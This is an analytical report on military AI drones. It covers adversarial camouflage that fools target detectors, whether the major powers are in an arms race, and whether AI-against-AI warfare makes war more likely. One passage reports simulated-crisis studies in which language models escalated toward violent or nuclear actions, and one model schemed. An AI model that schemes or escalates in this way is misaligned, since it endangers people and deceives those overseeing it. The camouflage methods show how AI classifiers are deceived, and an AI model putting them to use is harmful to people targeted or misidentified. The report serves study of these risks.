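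An army could also keep spare models and switch when the enemy learns to fool the current one. Zhang and colleagues tried this by dividing their training images among three models, each of which was weaker because it was trained on less data. Under an attack made without knowledge of the model, these three were right only 10 to 12 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for one model trained on all the images. Scrambling the pixels in a secret way before classification made attacks much less effective but lowered the model's normal accuracy by 20 per cent. An army with limited data would usually do better to train one model on all of it and update that model often.

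### Why battle footage is valuable

Retraining takes thousands of images, and the best place to get them is the battlefield. Drones there film the enemy's real trucks from the same heights and angles, and with the same cameras, dust and light, as when the detector is used. An army at peace cannot film an enemy's new camouflage in use, and a company that has only parade photographs of a truck will train a worse detector than one that has footage of it on the road.

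Ukraine has been collecting such material throughout the war. OCHI, a Ukrainian system, pools video from thousands of drone crews. Its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, told Reuters in December 2024 that it had gathered two million hours of footage since 2022. Pooling matters because a single unit may be the first to see a new pattern. If that unit shares its recordings, the other units can have a detector that recognises the pattern before they encounter it.

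Wang and colleagues point out that labels are the scarce resource for aerial cameras, because someone has to mark the vehicles by hand. Two million hours of video therefore provide less than two million hours of training data. At 60 pictures an hour, labelling 3,000 pictures would take 50 hours of work, so ten people could finish in a morning if they already knew which recordings to use.

Choosing the recordings is hard because the most useful pictures for retraining show trucks that both the software and the operator missed, and these are somewhere in the hours of video that nobody had a reason to watch. Videos of successful strikes show the trucks that the software or the operator found, so an army that trains the detector only on those videos will mostly give it examples of trucks it can already detect.

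Artificial pictures can fill part of the gap. Developers can add stripes digitally to old photographs of trucks as soon as they have seen the pattern once, or train on many invented patterns before the enemy uses any. Zheng and colleagues found that training existing defences on 94 kinds of patch improved average precision by about 15 per cent. If such training also works for whole-vehicle paint, some new patterns would fail from the first day, and T for those patterns would be close to zero. Developers would still need real footage to find out which ones.

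### What a lower threshold does to civilian traffic

When paint lowers a detector's scores, users can immediately lower the detection threshold. This recovers some of the missed trucks, but on a busy road it mainly endangers civilians, because more of their vehicles are mistaken for targets.

In an illustrative case, 20 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military. Before the enemy paints its vehicles, the detector flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilian ones. After the painting, the army lowers the threshold until the detector flags 90 per cent of the military vehicles, but it then also flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones.

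| | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the paint | 19 | About 10 | 66% |
| After the paint, with a lower threshold | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The classifier would wrongly flag about 49 of the 980 civilian vehicles (5 per cent) and correctly flag about 18 of the 20 military ones (90 per cent), so most of its flags would be wrong. With 2 military vehicles on the road instead of 20, fewer than 4 per cent of the flags would be correct.

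If a person checks every flag, the lower threshold means 67 checks instead of 29. At ten seconds each, that takes about 11 minutes instead of 5. The person will see mostly civilian cars and trucks, which makes it easier to stop paying attention. If the drone attacks whatever it flags, it will attack nearly three civilian vehicles for every military one, although the law requires attackers to spare civilians. A thermal camera would not help much, because a civilian truck has a hot engine too.

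The army could leave the threshold where it was and accept that more trucks will get through. Suppose the detector then flags 60 per cent of the painted trucks, or 12 of the 20, and the same 10 civilian vehicles as before. Lowering the threshold would find 6 more military trucks but flag 39 more civilian vehicles, or 6.5 for each additional truck.

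## Are the major powers in an arms race?

The United States, China and Russia are all building more drones and adding more AI to them, but much of the public evidence shows them learning from the war in Ukraine rather than responding to one another. By the strictest academic definition, they are probably not in an AI arms race. That could change if the US Congress approves the Pentagon's funding request and China's spending also accelerates. The term "arms race" better fits the contest between classifiers and the techniques used to fool them, though in the sense used in biology.

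### What the United States has requested and received

For 2027, the Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying troops under attack. A year earlier, it sought $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that the 2027 request includes another $21 billion for munitions, counter-drone technology and advanced systems such as robotic aircraft that fly with piloted fighters.

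Most of the increase would go through one small office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, whose funding would rise from $225.9 million to as much as $54.6 billion. This appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates" spending on all unmanned systems, so some of the apparent growth is probably money for older programmes, now listed under a new heading.

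The $53.6 billion request also covers much more than AI. According to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, the largest share, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned systems, and $14.4 billion would go towards defending against them. Logistics would get $13.5 billion, while "collaborative autonomy" would get only $4.5 billion. The remaining $4.3 billion would pay for staff and institutional systems.

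Congress may never provide most of this money. The administration wanted to pass $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence request through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that the senators who write the spending bills doubted there would be another reconciliation bill for defence. On 19 November, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) described the cuts to missile defence in the senators' own draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the bill, *Defense, 2027*, lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems and $14 billion for one type of piloted aircraft, the F-35.

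Deliveries are smaller still. The Pentagon's main programme for cheap attack drones, Drone Dominance, aims to buy more than 200,000 by 2027. It holds competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly companies' drones and the companies whose drones perform best receive orders. After the first Gauntlet, the Pentagon ordered 22,320 drones, according to its tracking site. By 25 August 2026 it had received 13,440, and only three of the eleven companies had finished their deliveries. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) attributes the delays to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, caused by a US law that keeps Chinese components out of these drones.

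Russia used 8,836 attack drones in one day at the start of December. At that rate, the American deliveries would have lasted about a day and a half.

The drones are improving. In the first Gauntlet, 24 per cent of drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models in the long-distance test reached 15 kilometres, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon now plans to buy about 60,000 more. Perennial Autonomy, which makes Ukraine's Hornets, came first in the "deep strike" category.

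US forces in the Middle East have received mostly defensive equipment. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that they received more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026.

The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 as a four-star headquarters that would combine buying drones with using them in the field. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, explains that the existing system had struggled to buy cheap drones in large numbers. A memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January for the Pentagon to choose a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. The command needs legislation, but Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm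 up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress does not act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has.

### What China shows in public

Chinese military writers expect war to become "intelligentized", meaning that AI will help to run sensors, weapons and command. They see this as the next stage after warfare that depended on machines and then on information networks. China's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 the Communist Party's congress called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities.

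Chinese doctrine is easier to find than evidence of what equipment units have. In March 2026, Chinese state television broadcast the first complete demonstration of Atlas, a system that launches a drone swarm from a ground vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a research institute of the state electronics group CETC as saying that China is speeding up its move from small demonstrations to large-scale use. The institute also warned that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat.

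At China's largest air show, in Zhuhai, manufacturers displayed drones designed for swarming and mass production, along with fighters that can fly with or without a pilot. *China displays swarm and strike drones at air show* (2026) notes that some of the aircraft were prototypes and that others would depend on close integration with sensors and command networks.

China's chain of command may be a bigger obstacle than its software. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the Chinese military's newspaper consider the chain of command too slow for drone warfare. They point to Delta, the Ukrainian system that shares battlefield information with front-line units. American analysts doubt that the Communist Party will let officers make more decisions themselves.

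China publishes no breakdown of its spending on drones or military AI, so analysts look for indirect evidence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) recommends using data from China's civilian drone companies and research institutes.

Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology have published research on deceiving AI, including the thermal patches that hid people from detectors in short-range tests. This shows an interest in the subject, but not that any Chinese unit carries such patches. Researchers in many countries study the same methods, so publishing them may have revealed little.

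### Russia builds for the war it is fighting

In recent years Russia has gained far more experience of drone warfare than the United States or China. In 2024 its defence ministry set up Rubikon, a drone centre that tests equipment, trains crews and fights at the front. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems in December 2024, and an officer in the branch said in November 2025 that it had been formed. A national drone project that runs to 2030 also pays for production, training and test sites, officially for civilian use.

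Russia can't build these drones without imports. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that the V2U, the Russian drone that searches for its own targets, ran its AI on an American Nvidia computer module fitted to a Chinese board. Roblin writes that Russia and Ukraine each build huge numbers of FPV drones with cheap Chinese parts. If China stopped selling those parts, it could therefore hurt Russia's programme more than any American purchase of drones would.

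| | In service | Shown or tested | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Thousands of cheap attack drones, many counter-drone systems | Newer models in the second Gauntlet | Millions of drones, Autonomous Warfare Command |
| China | No public count of AI-enabled drones | Atlas swarm, prototypes at Zhuhai | Move to large-scale use of swarms |
| Russia | Thousands of attack drones used daily, some that search for targets | New guidance, tried out in combat | Further drone production to 2030 |

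### Richardson's equations

All three states are clearly arming. To count as a race, the build-ups must also feed on each other. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who had driven ambulances in the First World War, described this process with two equations. Let x be the arms of one state and y the arms of its rival:

rate of change of x = k·y − a·x + g

rate of change of y = l·x − b·y + h

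The numbers k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure the burden of its own arms. The terms g and h cover everything else that makes a state arm. Richardson was thinking of old grievances, but a lesson from another country's war would also belong there.

The build-up levels off if the burdens outweigh the reactions:

a·b > k·l

The first state then settles at

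x = (b·g + k·h) ÷ (a·b − k·l)

Suppose both states have a burden of 0.5 and a constant push of $10 billion a year. With a reaction of 0.3, each settles at $50 billion, and with a reaction of 0.4, each settles at $100 billion. With 0.6, neither settles, and both keep arming until something outside the equations stops them, such as bankruptcy, an agreement or a war. A small change in how strongly states react can therefore matter more than a large change in their original reasons for arming.

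Richardson applied his equations to the years before 1914. The combined military budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from about £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913, in yearly steps of roughly £6, £10, £24 and £50 million. Each increase was almost proportional to the amount by which the total exceeded £194 million, as the equations predict for a runaway race. But four increases are very little data, and many other curves would fit them. He also chose years that he knew had ended in war.

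If one side does not react, k or l is zero and the stability condition always holds, so it matters whether both sides are reacting. The evidence on this is mixed. When the Pentagon launched its Replicator drone programme in 2023, Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks said that it was meant to overcome China's advantage in mass. China complained in its 2019 white paper that the United States had significantly increased its military spending and intensified competition among major countries.

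However, the officials who presented the American budget requests of 2026 talked mostly about Ukraine. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped brief reporters on them, cited Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and on a large scale. Hegseth also based his argument for the new command on that war. The Star's *How quickly is China learning from the Ukraine war's latest drone tactics?* (2026) calls Beijing's study of these tactics the most systematic of any outside power. Two states that study the same war will tend to buy more drones at the same time, even if neither considers the other's budget.

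### What one number for "arms" leaves out

Richardson measured arms in money, but a dollar buys more weapons in some countries than in others. A Russian factory can build drones with cheap Chinese parts, while an American company has to buy more expensive ones, so equal budgets could produce very unequal fleets.

Spending figures also don't distinguish between attack and defence. A rival has less reason to respond if the United States buys a thousand interceptors that can only hit drones than if it spends the same amount on a thousand long-range attack drones.

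For AI, the largest omission from Richardson's equations is that a trick can change a fleet's value without changing its size. Suppose a state owns 200,000 drones whose software recognises a target four times out of five. The fleet is then worth about 160,000 successful recognitions. If the enemy finds a disguise that cuts the rate to one in five, that falls to 40,000, though the enemy has bought no weapons and neither budget has changed. The owner may order more drones or may only need to retrain the model, and the equations do not distinguish between these responses.

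### The security dilemma

A state can respond to a rival's arms even if neither wants a war. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in 1978 that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer also make others less safe, which researchers call the security dilemma. The others may then arm as well, and the first state may end up no safer than before.

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) uses the dilemma to explain why military competition in AI is risky. He cites the scholar Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure is not always a mistake, since it may deter an attack. But if the rival responds in kind, both states could spend heavily and end up with the same military balance as before, or both could adopt a weapon that makes war worse. Germany developed poison gas in the First World War partly because it feared that France was doing so.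 Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither side gained much advantage.

Jervis thought the security dilemma was milder when states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Interceptor drones are fairly easy to recognize as defensive, but autonomy is hard to see. A drone that needs a person's approval for each strike can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. A rival therefore cannot count autonomous weapons from satellite photographs as it could count missile silos.

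States therefore have a reason to prepare for the worst. A foreign defence executive at Zhuhai said of the untested Chinese systems that "at a certain point military rivals have to assume it's real, and dangerous". If American planners reason this way, a prototype displayed there can raise American military spending whether or not it works.

The dilemma can also lower quality, because a state that fears being late may test less. Scharre's example is the V-22, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. An army that rushes a classifier into service in the same way might miss weaknesses that testing would have found, and an enemy could find them first.

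### Scharre's case against the label

Scharre nevertheless argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of its benefits lie outside the military. Countries that adopt it early may become richer and more powerful, as the early industrialisers did, but this is a race to adopt a technology rather than to build weapons.

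Scharre then applied the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race. It requires the military spending of at least two states to grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry rather than for domestic reasons. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign and defence policies. Wallace took real growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year as the historical norm and associated arms races with growth above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25 per cent. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and policies, but concluded that they did not meet the one on spending. By an outside estimate, the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget.

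He still held this view in December 2025, when he told 80,000 Hours that the share was about 1 per cent: "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority." The Pentagon's real priority, he said, was the F-35. He preferred to call the rivalry an "adoption competition", decided by which military learns to use the technology well. If the leading American laboratories are 6 to 12 months ahead of the Chinese ones but the US military is 5 to 10 years behind those American laboratories, their lead gives it very little advantage.

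### The case for the label

Scharre's argument was sound for 2021, but one part of it does not apply well to drones. AI may be like electricity, but a one-way attack drone is a weapon, and a state can count the ones it buys. An arms race also does not have to involve a state's whole military budget. Scharre calls the naval competition between Britain and Germany before 1914 a classic arms race, and it was mainly about battleships. By the same standard, the United States and China could be in a drone race even if their total spending on AI remained small.

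The American request of $53.6 billion for autonomous systems is four times the previous year's figure, and Bloomberg Government puts the increase in the whole defence request at 42 per cent. Both increases are far above Wallace's threshold. Scharre acknowledged in 2021 that other scholars used different thresholds, and some definitions have no clear numerical threshold. The label "arms race" is already defensible under a definition that requires only rapid growth in weapons and some sign of mutual reaction.

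But the large figures are requests. The drone money in the Senate committee's summary comes to about 0.6 per cent of its bill, less than half of what the same bill would spend on the F-35. This still fits Scharre's view of American priorities. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes the committee's total as the largest for any year in real terms, yet only 3.22 per cent of national income. That share is well below the Cold War average. The full $1.5 trillion would be roughly 4.5 per cent.

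Wallace also requires at least two states to speed up together. China's official defence budget grew 7.2 per cent each year from 2023 to 2025. This growth is above his norm but below the range he associated with races, and the official figure leaves out some military spending. Russia's budget has grown much faster, but mainly because Russia is fighting a war.

The United States and China are therefore competing militarily and show some signs of reacting to each other, but the publicly available figures do not yet establish an arms race in Wallace's sense. If Congress provided most of the requested money and China's growth rose above 10 per cent in response, the label would become hard to reject. Talk of a race can also help cause one. Scharre advised governments to avoid the phrase because it may encourage rivals to take shortcuts on testing.

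### Deception as a game

Biologists use "arms race" in its other sense, a cycle of measure and countermeasure. Scharre cites the zoologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, who described escalating adaptations between predators and prey, such as better camouflage and sharper eyes. Scharre applies the idea to the speed of warfare, but it also closely describes the contest between detectors and disguises.

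Computer scientists turned this contest into a formal game in 2004. Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, in *Adversarial Classification*, studied spammers and spam filters. Earlier filters had treated spam as if it came from nature, with fixed habits that a program could learn once. Dalvi and colleagues assumed instead that the spammer reacts to the filter. In simplified form, the spammer starts with a message x and looks for a disguised version x′:

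choose x′ to maximise U(C(x′)) − W(x, x′)

C(x′) is the filter's decision about the disguised message, U is what that decision is worth to the spammer, and W is the cost of the disguise. A spammer makes the lowest-cost change that gets the message through, or none if even that costs more than the message is worth.

The filter can use the same calculation to check whether a spammer could easily have turned a piece of spam into an innocent-looking message. If so, it rates the message as more likely to be spam. In tests on real e-mail collections, this filter did much better than an ordinary one against a spammer who adapts.

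The same reasoning applies to the Russian army truck rebuilt to look like a civilian dump truck. If a road had 40 real dump trucks and 10 disguised ones, an ordinary detector would classify all 50 as civilian. A detector adjusted for such disguises would give each truck a one-in-five chance of being military. That may justify a closer look by a person, but not an attack.

Dalvi and colleagues assumed that each player knew a great deal about the other, and mostly studied one move and one reply, whereas armies know less about each other and respond to each other repeatedly. A small made-up game illustrates what could happen under those conditions. The painters choose plain or striped trucks, and the developers choose an ordinary detector or one trained on stripes, which is worse at finding plain trucks. The table shows the share of trucks that go undetected.

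| | Ordinary detector | Stripe-trained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain truck | 10% | 40% |
| Striped truck | 50% | 5% |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If all the trucks are plain, the developers use the ordinary detector, so the painters add stripes, so the developers switch detectors, so the painters go back to plain trucks. The painters do best to stripe a random 40 per cent of their trucks. With either detector, 26 per cent then get through:

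0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 50% = 26%

0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 5% = 26%

By the same reasoning, the developers should put the stripe-trained detector on about 53 per cent of their drones.

An army that paints all its trucks the same way makes it easy for the enemy to choose what to train its detector on, so a mixture of plain, striped and disguised trucks may be sensible even if it looks disorganised. This assumes that learning to find striped trucks makes the detector worse at finding plain ones. If a larger model could find both, the enemy would use it, and the army would need another way to hide its trucks.

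### Foil strips and the fear of being copied

A player who has found a good trick also has to decide when to use it, because using it may teach the enemy how to counter and copy it. Britain and Germany had this problem with strips of metal foil during the Second World War.

A strip reflects radar especially well when its length is about half the radar's wavelength. Germany's Würzburg radar, which directed guns and night fighters, had a wavelength of about 54 centimetres, so strips about 27 centimetres long worked well against it. An aircraft that dropped thousands of them created a cloud of false echoes, and radar operators could not pick out the real bombers.

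British scientists had developed the strips, codenamed Window, by early 1942. Bomber Command nearly used them that spring but held back after the government's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and the head of Fighter Command warned that German bombers could use the same method against British radar. German engineers had also discovered the effect and called their strips Düppel. Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, stopped their work for fear that the British, who already had their own strips, would learn of it.

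Britain finally dropped the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. Of 791 bombers, 12 did not return. At the loss rate of earlier raids on the city, about 6 per cent, Britain would have lost about 47.

The surprise did not last. Within weeks Germany was relying more on fighter pilots who searched for bombers by eye in the light of fires and searchlights. Later that year it introduced an aircraft radar with a longer wavelength, which the existing strips hardly affected. Britain obtained one of these radars only in July 1944, when a German night fighter landed in England by mistake. The British then cut strips to suit the radar.

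Germany also copied the trick, using foil over Britain from October 1943. But by then it had few bombers to send, and the foil was less effective against newer British radars.

The delay was more reasonable than the mutual secrecy makes it look. The benefit of such a trick can be written as

aircraft saved = s × N × T

where s is the share of sorties it saves from loss, N the number of sorties a week and T the number of weeks until the enemy adapts. If the trick works equally well for both sides and lasts equally long, only N differs, so the side that flies more gains more from a world in which everybody uses it. In 1942 Britain still had reason to fear large German raids. By the summer of 1943 its own bomber force was far larger than anything Germany could send against it, and waiting longer would mainly have cost British crews.

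### How far hidden flaws in AI resemble foil

Suppose an army discovers that a pattern makes enemy drones overlook its missile launchers. If it paints the pattern on every truck in a minor battle, the enemy may notice, film the trucks and retrain the drones' model before the launchers need protection. As with foil, the army may do better to save the pattern for an important operation.

The fear that an enemy will copy a trick, which applied to foil, can also apply to deceptive patterns. Armies that both use YOLO detectors may share the same weaknesses, so an army that reveals a pattern may show its enemy how to fool that army's own drones. The state with the largest fleet of similar drones has the most to lose, much as the side with more bombers had the most to gain from foil. The United States will face this problem if it buys millions of drones and runs closely related software on them.

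The comparison fails in other respects, which mostly make hidden flaws less valuable than foil. The strips worked because of the laws of physics, and they would still have worked on an unmodified Würzburg a year later. A flaw in a model can disappear when the developers retrain it for some unrelated reason, without anyone knowing that it was there. Say a flaw has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each monthly update. After a year, the chance that it still works is

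0.8¹² ≈ 7%

If an army saves this trick for the right moment, it will probably no longer work by then, so the army has a stronger reason than Britain had to use it early.

A pattern meant to fool an enemy's AI model is also harder to test than the foil used against radar in the Second World War. British commandos took parts of a German Würzburg radar from the French coast in February 1942, and scientists could test foil by dropping it in front of radars at home. An army without a copy of the enemy's current model has to test its pattern on a substitute.

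On the other hand, using a deceptive pattern may reveal less. German operators knew at once that something was wrong because their screens filled with echoes. A drone that overlooks a patterned truck reports nothing, and an army may miss thousands of chances before it suspects a trick. The pattern could therefore stay secret even after it is used, at least until someone compares the drones' video with what was really on the road.

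Such secrecy also makes it harder to tell whether there is an arms race. In Richardson's model, states react to arms they can see, and Wallace's definition depends on measurable budgets. A handful of programmers could find a flaw in an enemy's detector and keep it secret at almost no cost, so neither approach would detect it. The enemy might learn of the flaw only when its drones failed, or might overestimate the threat and spend heavily to guard against flaws that nobody had found.

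## Does AI against AI make war more likely or harder to stop?

Using AI against AI might make war both more likely and harder to stop, but so far there is little evidence that it does either. The fear that machines will start a war rests mainly on an analogy with stock markets, false alarms from the Cold War and small wargames. In one of those games, officers who lost a drone retaliated less than officers who lost a crewed aircraft, which suggests that machines could make war less likely. The risk looks greatest where AI might find a nuclear power's hidden missiles. In that case, the ability to deceive AI may help keep the peace.

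### When striking first pays

Crisis stability is the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first or escalating quickly. Consider a government that wants peace but fears an attack. Let S be its losses if it strikes first, W its losses if the enemy does, and p the chance that the enemy will attack if it waits. Waiting costs p × W on average, so striking first costs less only if

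p > S ÷ W

If S is 60 and W is 100, the government gains by striking only if it thinks the other side is more than 60 per cent likely to attack. If surprise would cut its losses from striking to 20, that threshold falls to 20 per cent.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) argued that swarms of autonomous weapons would strengthen the incentive to attack first. Swarms put no crews at risk, can be cheap and are hard to stop because they can attack from many directions at once. The argument depends on swarms remaining hard to stop. They acknowledged that nobody knew how countermeasures would develop, and the armies in Ukraine have since found several, including nets and interceptor drones.

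### Fighting at machine speed

War could also begin without any government deciding that it pays. Horowitz (2019), in *When Speed Kills*, examined two features of autonomous weapons that might cause this: they act faster, and people control them less. The argument runs as follows:

1. In a fast fight, the side that waits for human approval loses its weapons.
2. Both sides therefore let machines return fire without asking.
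3. People need minutes or hours to check what happened and contact the other government.
4. So the shooting can spread before anyone has a chance to stop it.

Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together during a crisis. One swarm's software mistakes a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and has a split second to evade or fire.

The first premise is true of some weapons, such as the guns that defend ships against missiles. The argument is weak where it moves from a short exchange of fire to a war. Two drone swarms might destroy each other in a minute, but a government would still have to decide whether to send more.

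In a more convincing version of the argument, people make the dangerous decision themselves, months before any machine fires. NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that machine speed can bring a faster defeat as well as a faster victory. A government that expects to lose its army within a day might let local commanders use nuclear weapons without further orders, or plan to launch them as soon as it detects an attack.

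*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that tested some of these ideas in a conventional conflict. Players had crewed and uncrewed forces and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems. Some used the settings to show resolve. A commander who switches a ship to automatic fire looks determined, but also gives up time in which to back down. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.

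This is evidence that experienced people can imagine such an escalation and play it out. One game can't show how likely that escalation is, because other groups would have to play the same crisis without autonomous systems as a comparison. Wong and colleagues call their study exploratory and recommend more games.

### The flash-crash analogy

On 6 May 2010 US share indices plunged, erasing almost $1 trillion in market value, and recovered in less than half an hour. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators traced the crash to one very large sell order and the automatic selling that followed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes the crash as a feedback loop in which each program's output changed the input of the others.

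Something similar could happen between armies if each side's weapons react to the other's and neither side can test its software against the enemy's beforehand. Suppose one side answers each attack with k times as much force, and the other with l times as much. After both have replied, the violence has grown by a factor of

k × l

Ten rounds multiply the original force by about 38 if both factors are 1.2, but the exchange dies out if both are 0.9. Each designer can choose one factor but has to guess the other, so two programs that each look moderate can be dangerous together.

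The analogy understates the danger in one respect, because an exchange can suspend trading, as automatic "circuit breakers" did in 2010, but no authority above the United States and China could halt their drones. It also overstates how quickly and how far the fighting could escalate. A sell order costs almost nothing and arrives in a fraction of a second, whereas a drone has to fly to its target and can usually attack only once. A runaway battle between two swarms would end when they ran out of drones, though the losses might persuade a government to continue the fight.

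The feedback loop is well documented in markets, but applying it to war is still an analogy, since there appears to be no public record of two armies' weapons triggering each other in this way.

### Language models in simulated crises

Armies may also use AI to advise commanders, and researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played national leaders. They could negotiate trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were still more common, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

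*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models in simulated nuclear crises and found that they behaved very differently from one another. Claude managed escalation much as a skilled human might, GPT was too optimistic, and Gemini schemed. A crisis could therefore develop differently depending on which models the two sides used. The study also notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

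*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with those of three OpenAI models simulating such teams. The scenario was a crisis between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the more capable GPT-4o matched them on only 9. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. All three models are now obsolete, but the result is a good reason not to substitute simulated teams for human ones.

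### An attack that isn't there

A deceived classifier could mislead the people who decide on war even if it controls no weapons. Danks considered this the main danger in his essay for IEEE Spectrum. If someone feeds surveillance software an input that it misclassifies as an attack, and nobody can check the original data in time, leaders may respond to an attack that never happened.

The closest historical case is a false alarm in 1983, which involved neither machine learning nor enemy deception. The Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction instead.

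Petrov's doubt was also sound statistically. Suppose a warning system checks the sky once a minute and raises a false alarm once in a million checks. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so it will raise a false alarm about every two years. A real nuclear attack may never come, so almost every alarm will be false even though the system is extremely accurate. An AI system has a further weakness. There are no recordings of nuclear attacks to train it on, so its developers would have to use simulations.

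Making the software explain its conclusions is one possible safeguard, but the explanations can be manipulated too. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) describes an experiment in which a program still recognised a truck in a slightly altered picture, but its explanation attributed that answer to the cloudy sky behind the truck. An officer who saw that explanation might reject a correct report.

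It is less clear who would want to cause a false alarm. A state that plans to attack wants the enemy's software to miss the attack, and a state with no such plan has good reason to avoid looking as if it had one. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight is a more plausible culprit. The rivals themselves seem more likely to use deception to hide a real attack than to fake one.

### Cheap drones and the cost of using force

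Leaders hesitate to use force partly because their own soldiers may die and their voters may object. Drones carry no crew and cost much less, so leaders will probably use force more often, and each use could start a larger conflict. Altmann and Sauer quote Christof Heyns, then a UN expert on unlawful killings, who said that drones make it easier for states to use deadly force on other states' territory.

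The last step of this argument doesn't follow if drones also make the response milder. In *Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) tested this by randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Four teams learned that a hostile state had shot down a US reconnaissance drone, and three learned that it had shot down a crewed US reconnaissance aircraft, killing all four crew members. All three teams that had lost a crew planned airstrikes, but none of the drone teams did.

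Seven teams is a tiny sample, but all three that lost a crew ordered strikes and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three teams were going to order strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that they would be the three that lost a crew is 1 in 35 (about 3 per cent). But the result only covers the loss of an unarmed drone. A country whose citizens die in a drone attack has no reason to respond more calmly because the attacker put none of its own people at risk.

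The overall risk therefore depends on two changes that work against each other:

risk of a wider conflict ≈ number of incidents × chance that each one escalates

If drones cause five times as many incidents, each a quarter as likely to escalate, the overall risk of escalation rises by 25 per cent. If they only triple the number of incidents, the risk falls by 25 per cent. Nobody has measured how drones change the number of incidents or the likelihood that each one escalates in real crises.

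Drones may also weaken deterrence. The RAND game suggested that crewed forces deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a state that puts its own people in danger looks more committed to fighting.

### When a government distrusts its own AI

A government that suspects that an enemy has compromised its AI might strike before its own defences fail, or hold back because its own attack might fail. The threshold described at the start of this section explains why both are possible.

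| What the government fears | S | W | Strikes first if an attack is more likely than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Its defensive AI may fail | 60 | 150 | 40% |
| Its attacking AI may fail | 90 | 100 | 90% |
| Both may fail | 90 | 150 | 60% |

With these invented numbers, a first strike becomes more attractive when leaders doubt their defences and less attractive when they doubt their weapons, and the two effects can cancel out. Anyone who argues that uncertainty leads to early strikes therefore has to explain why leaders would distrust their defences more than their weapons.

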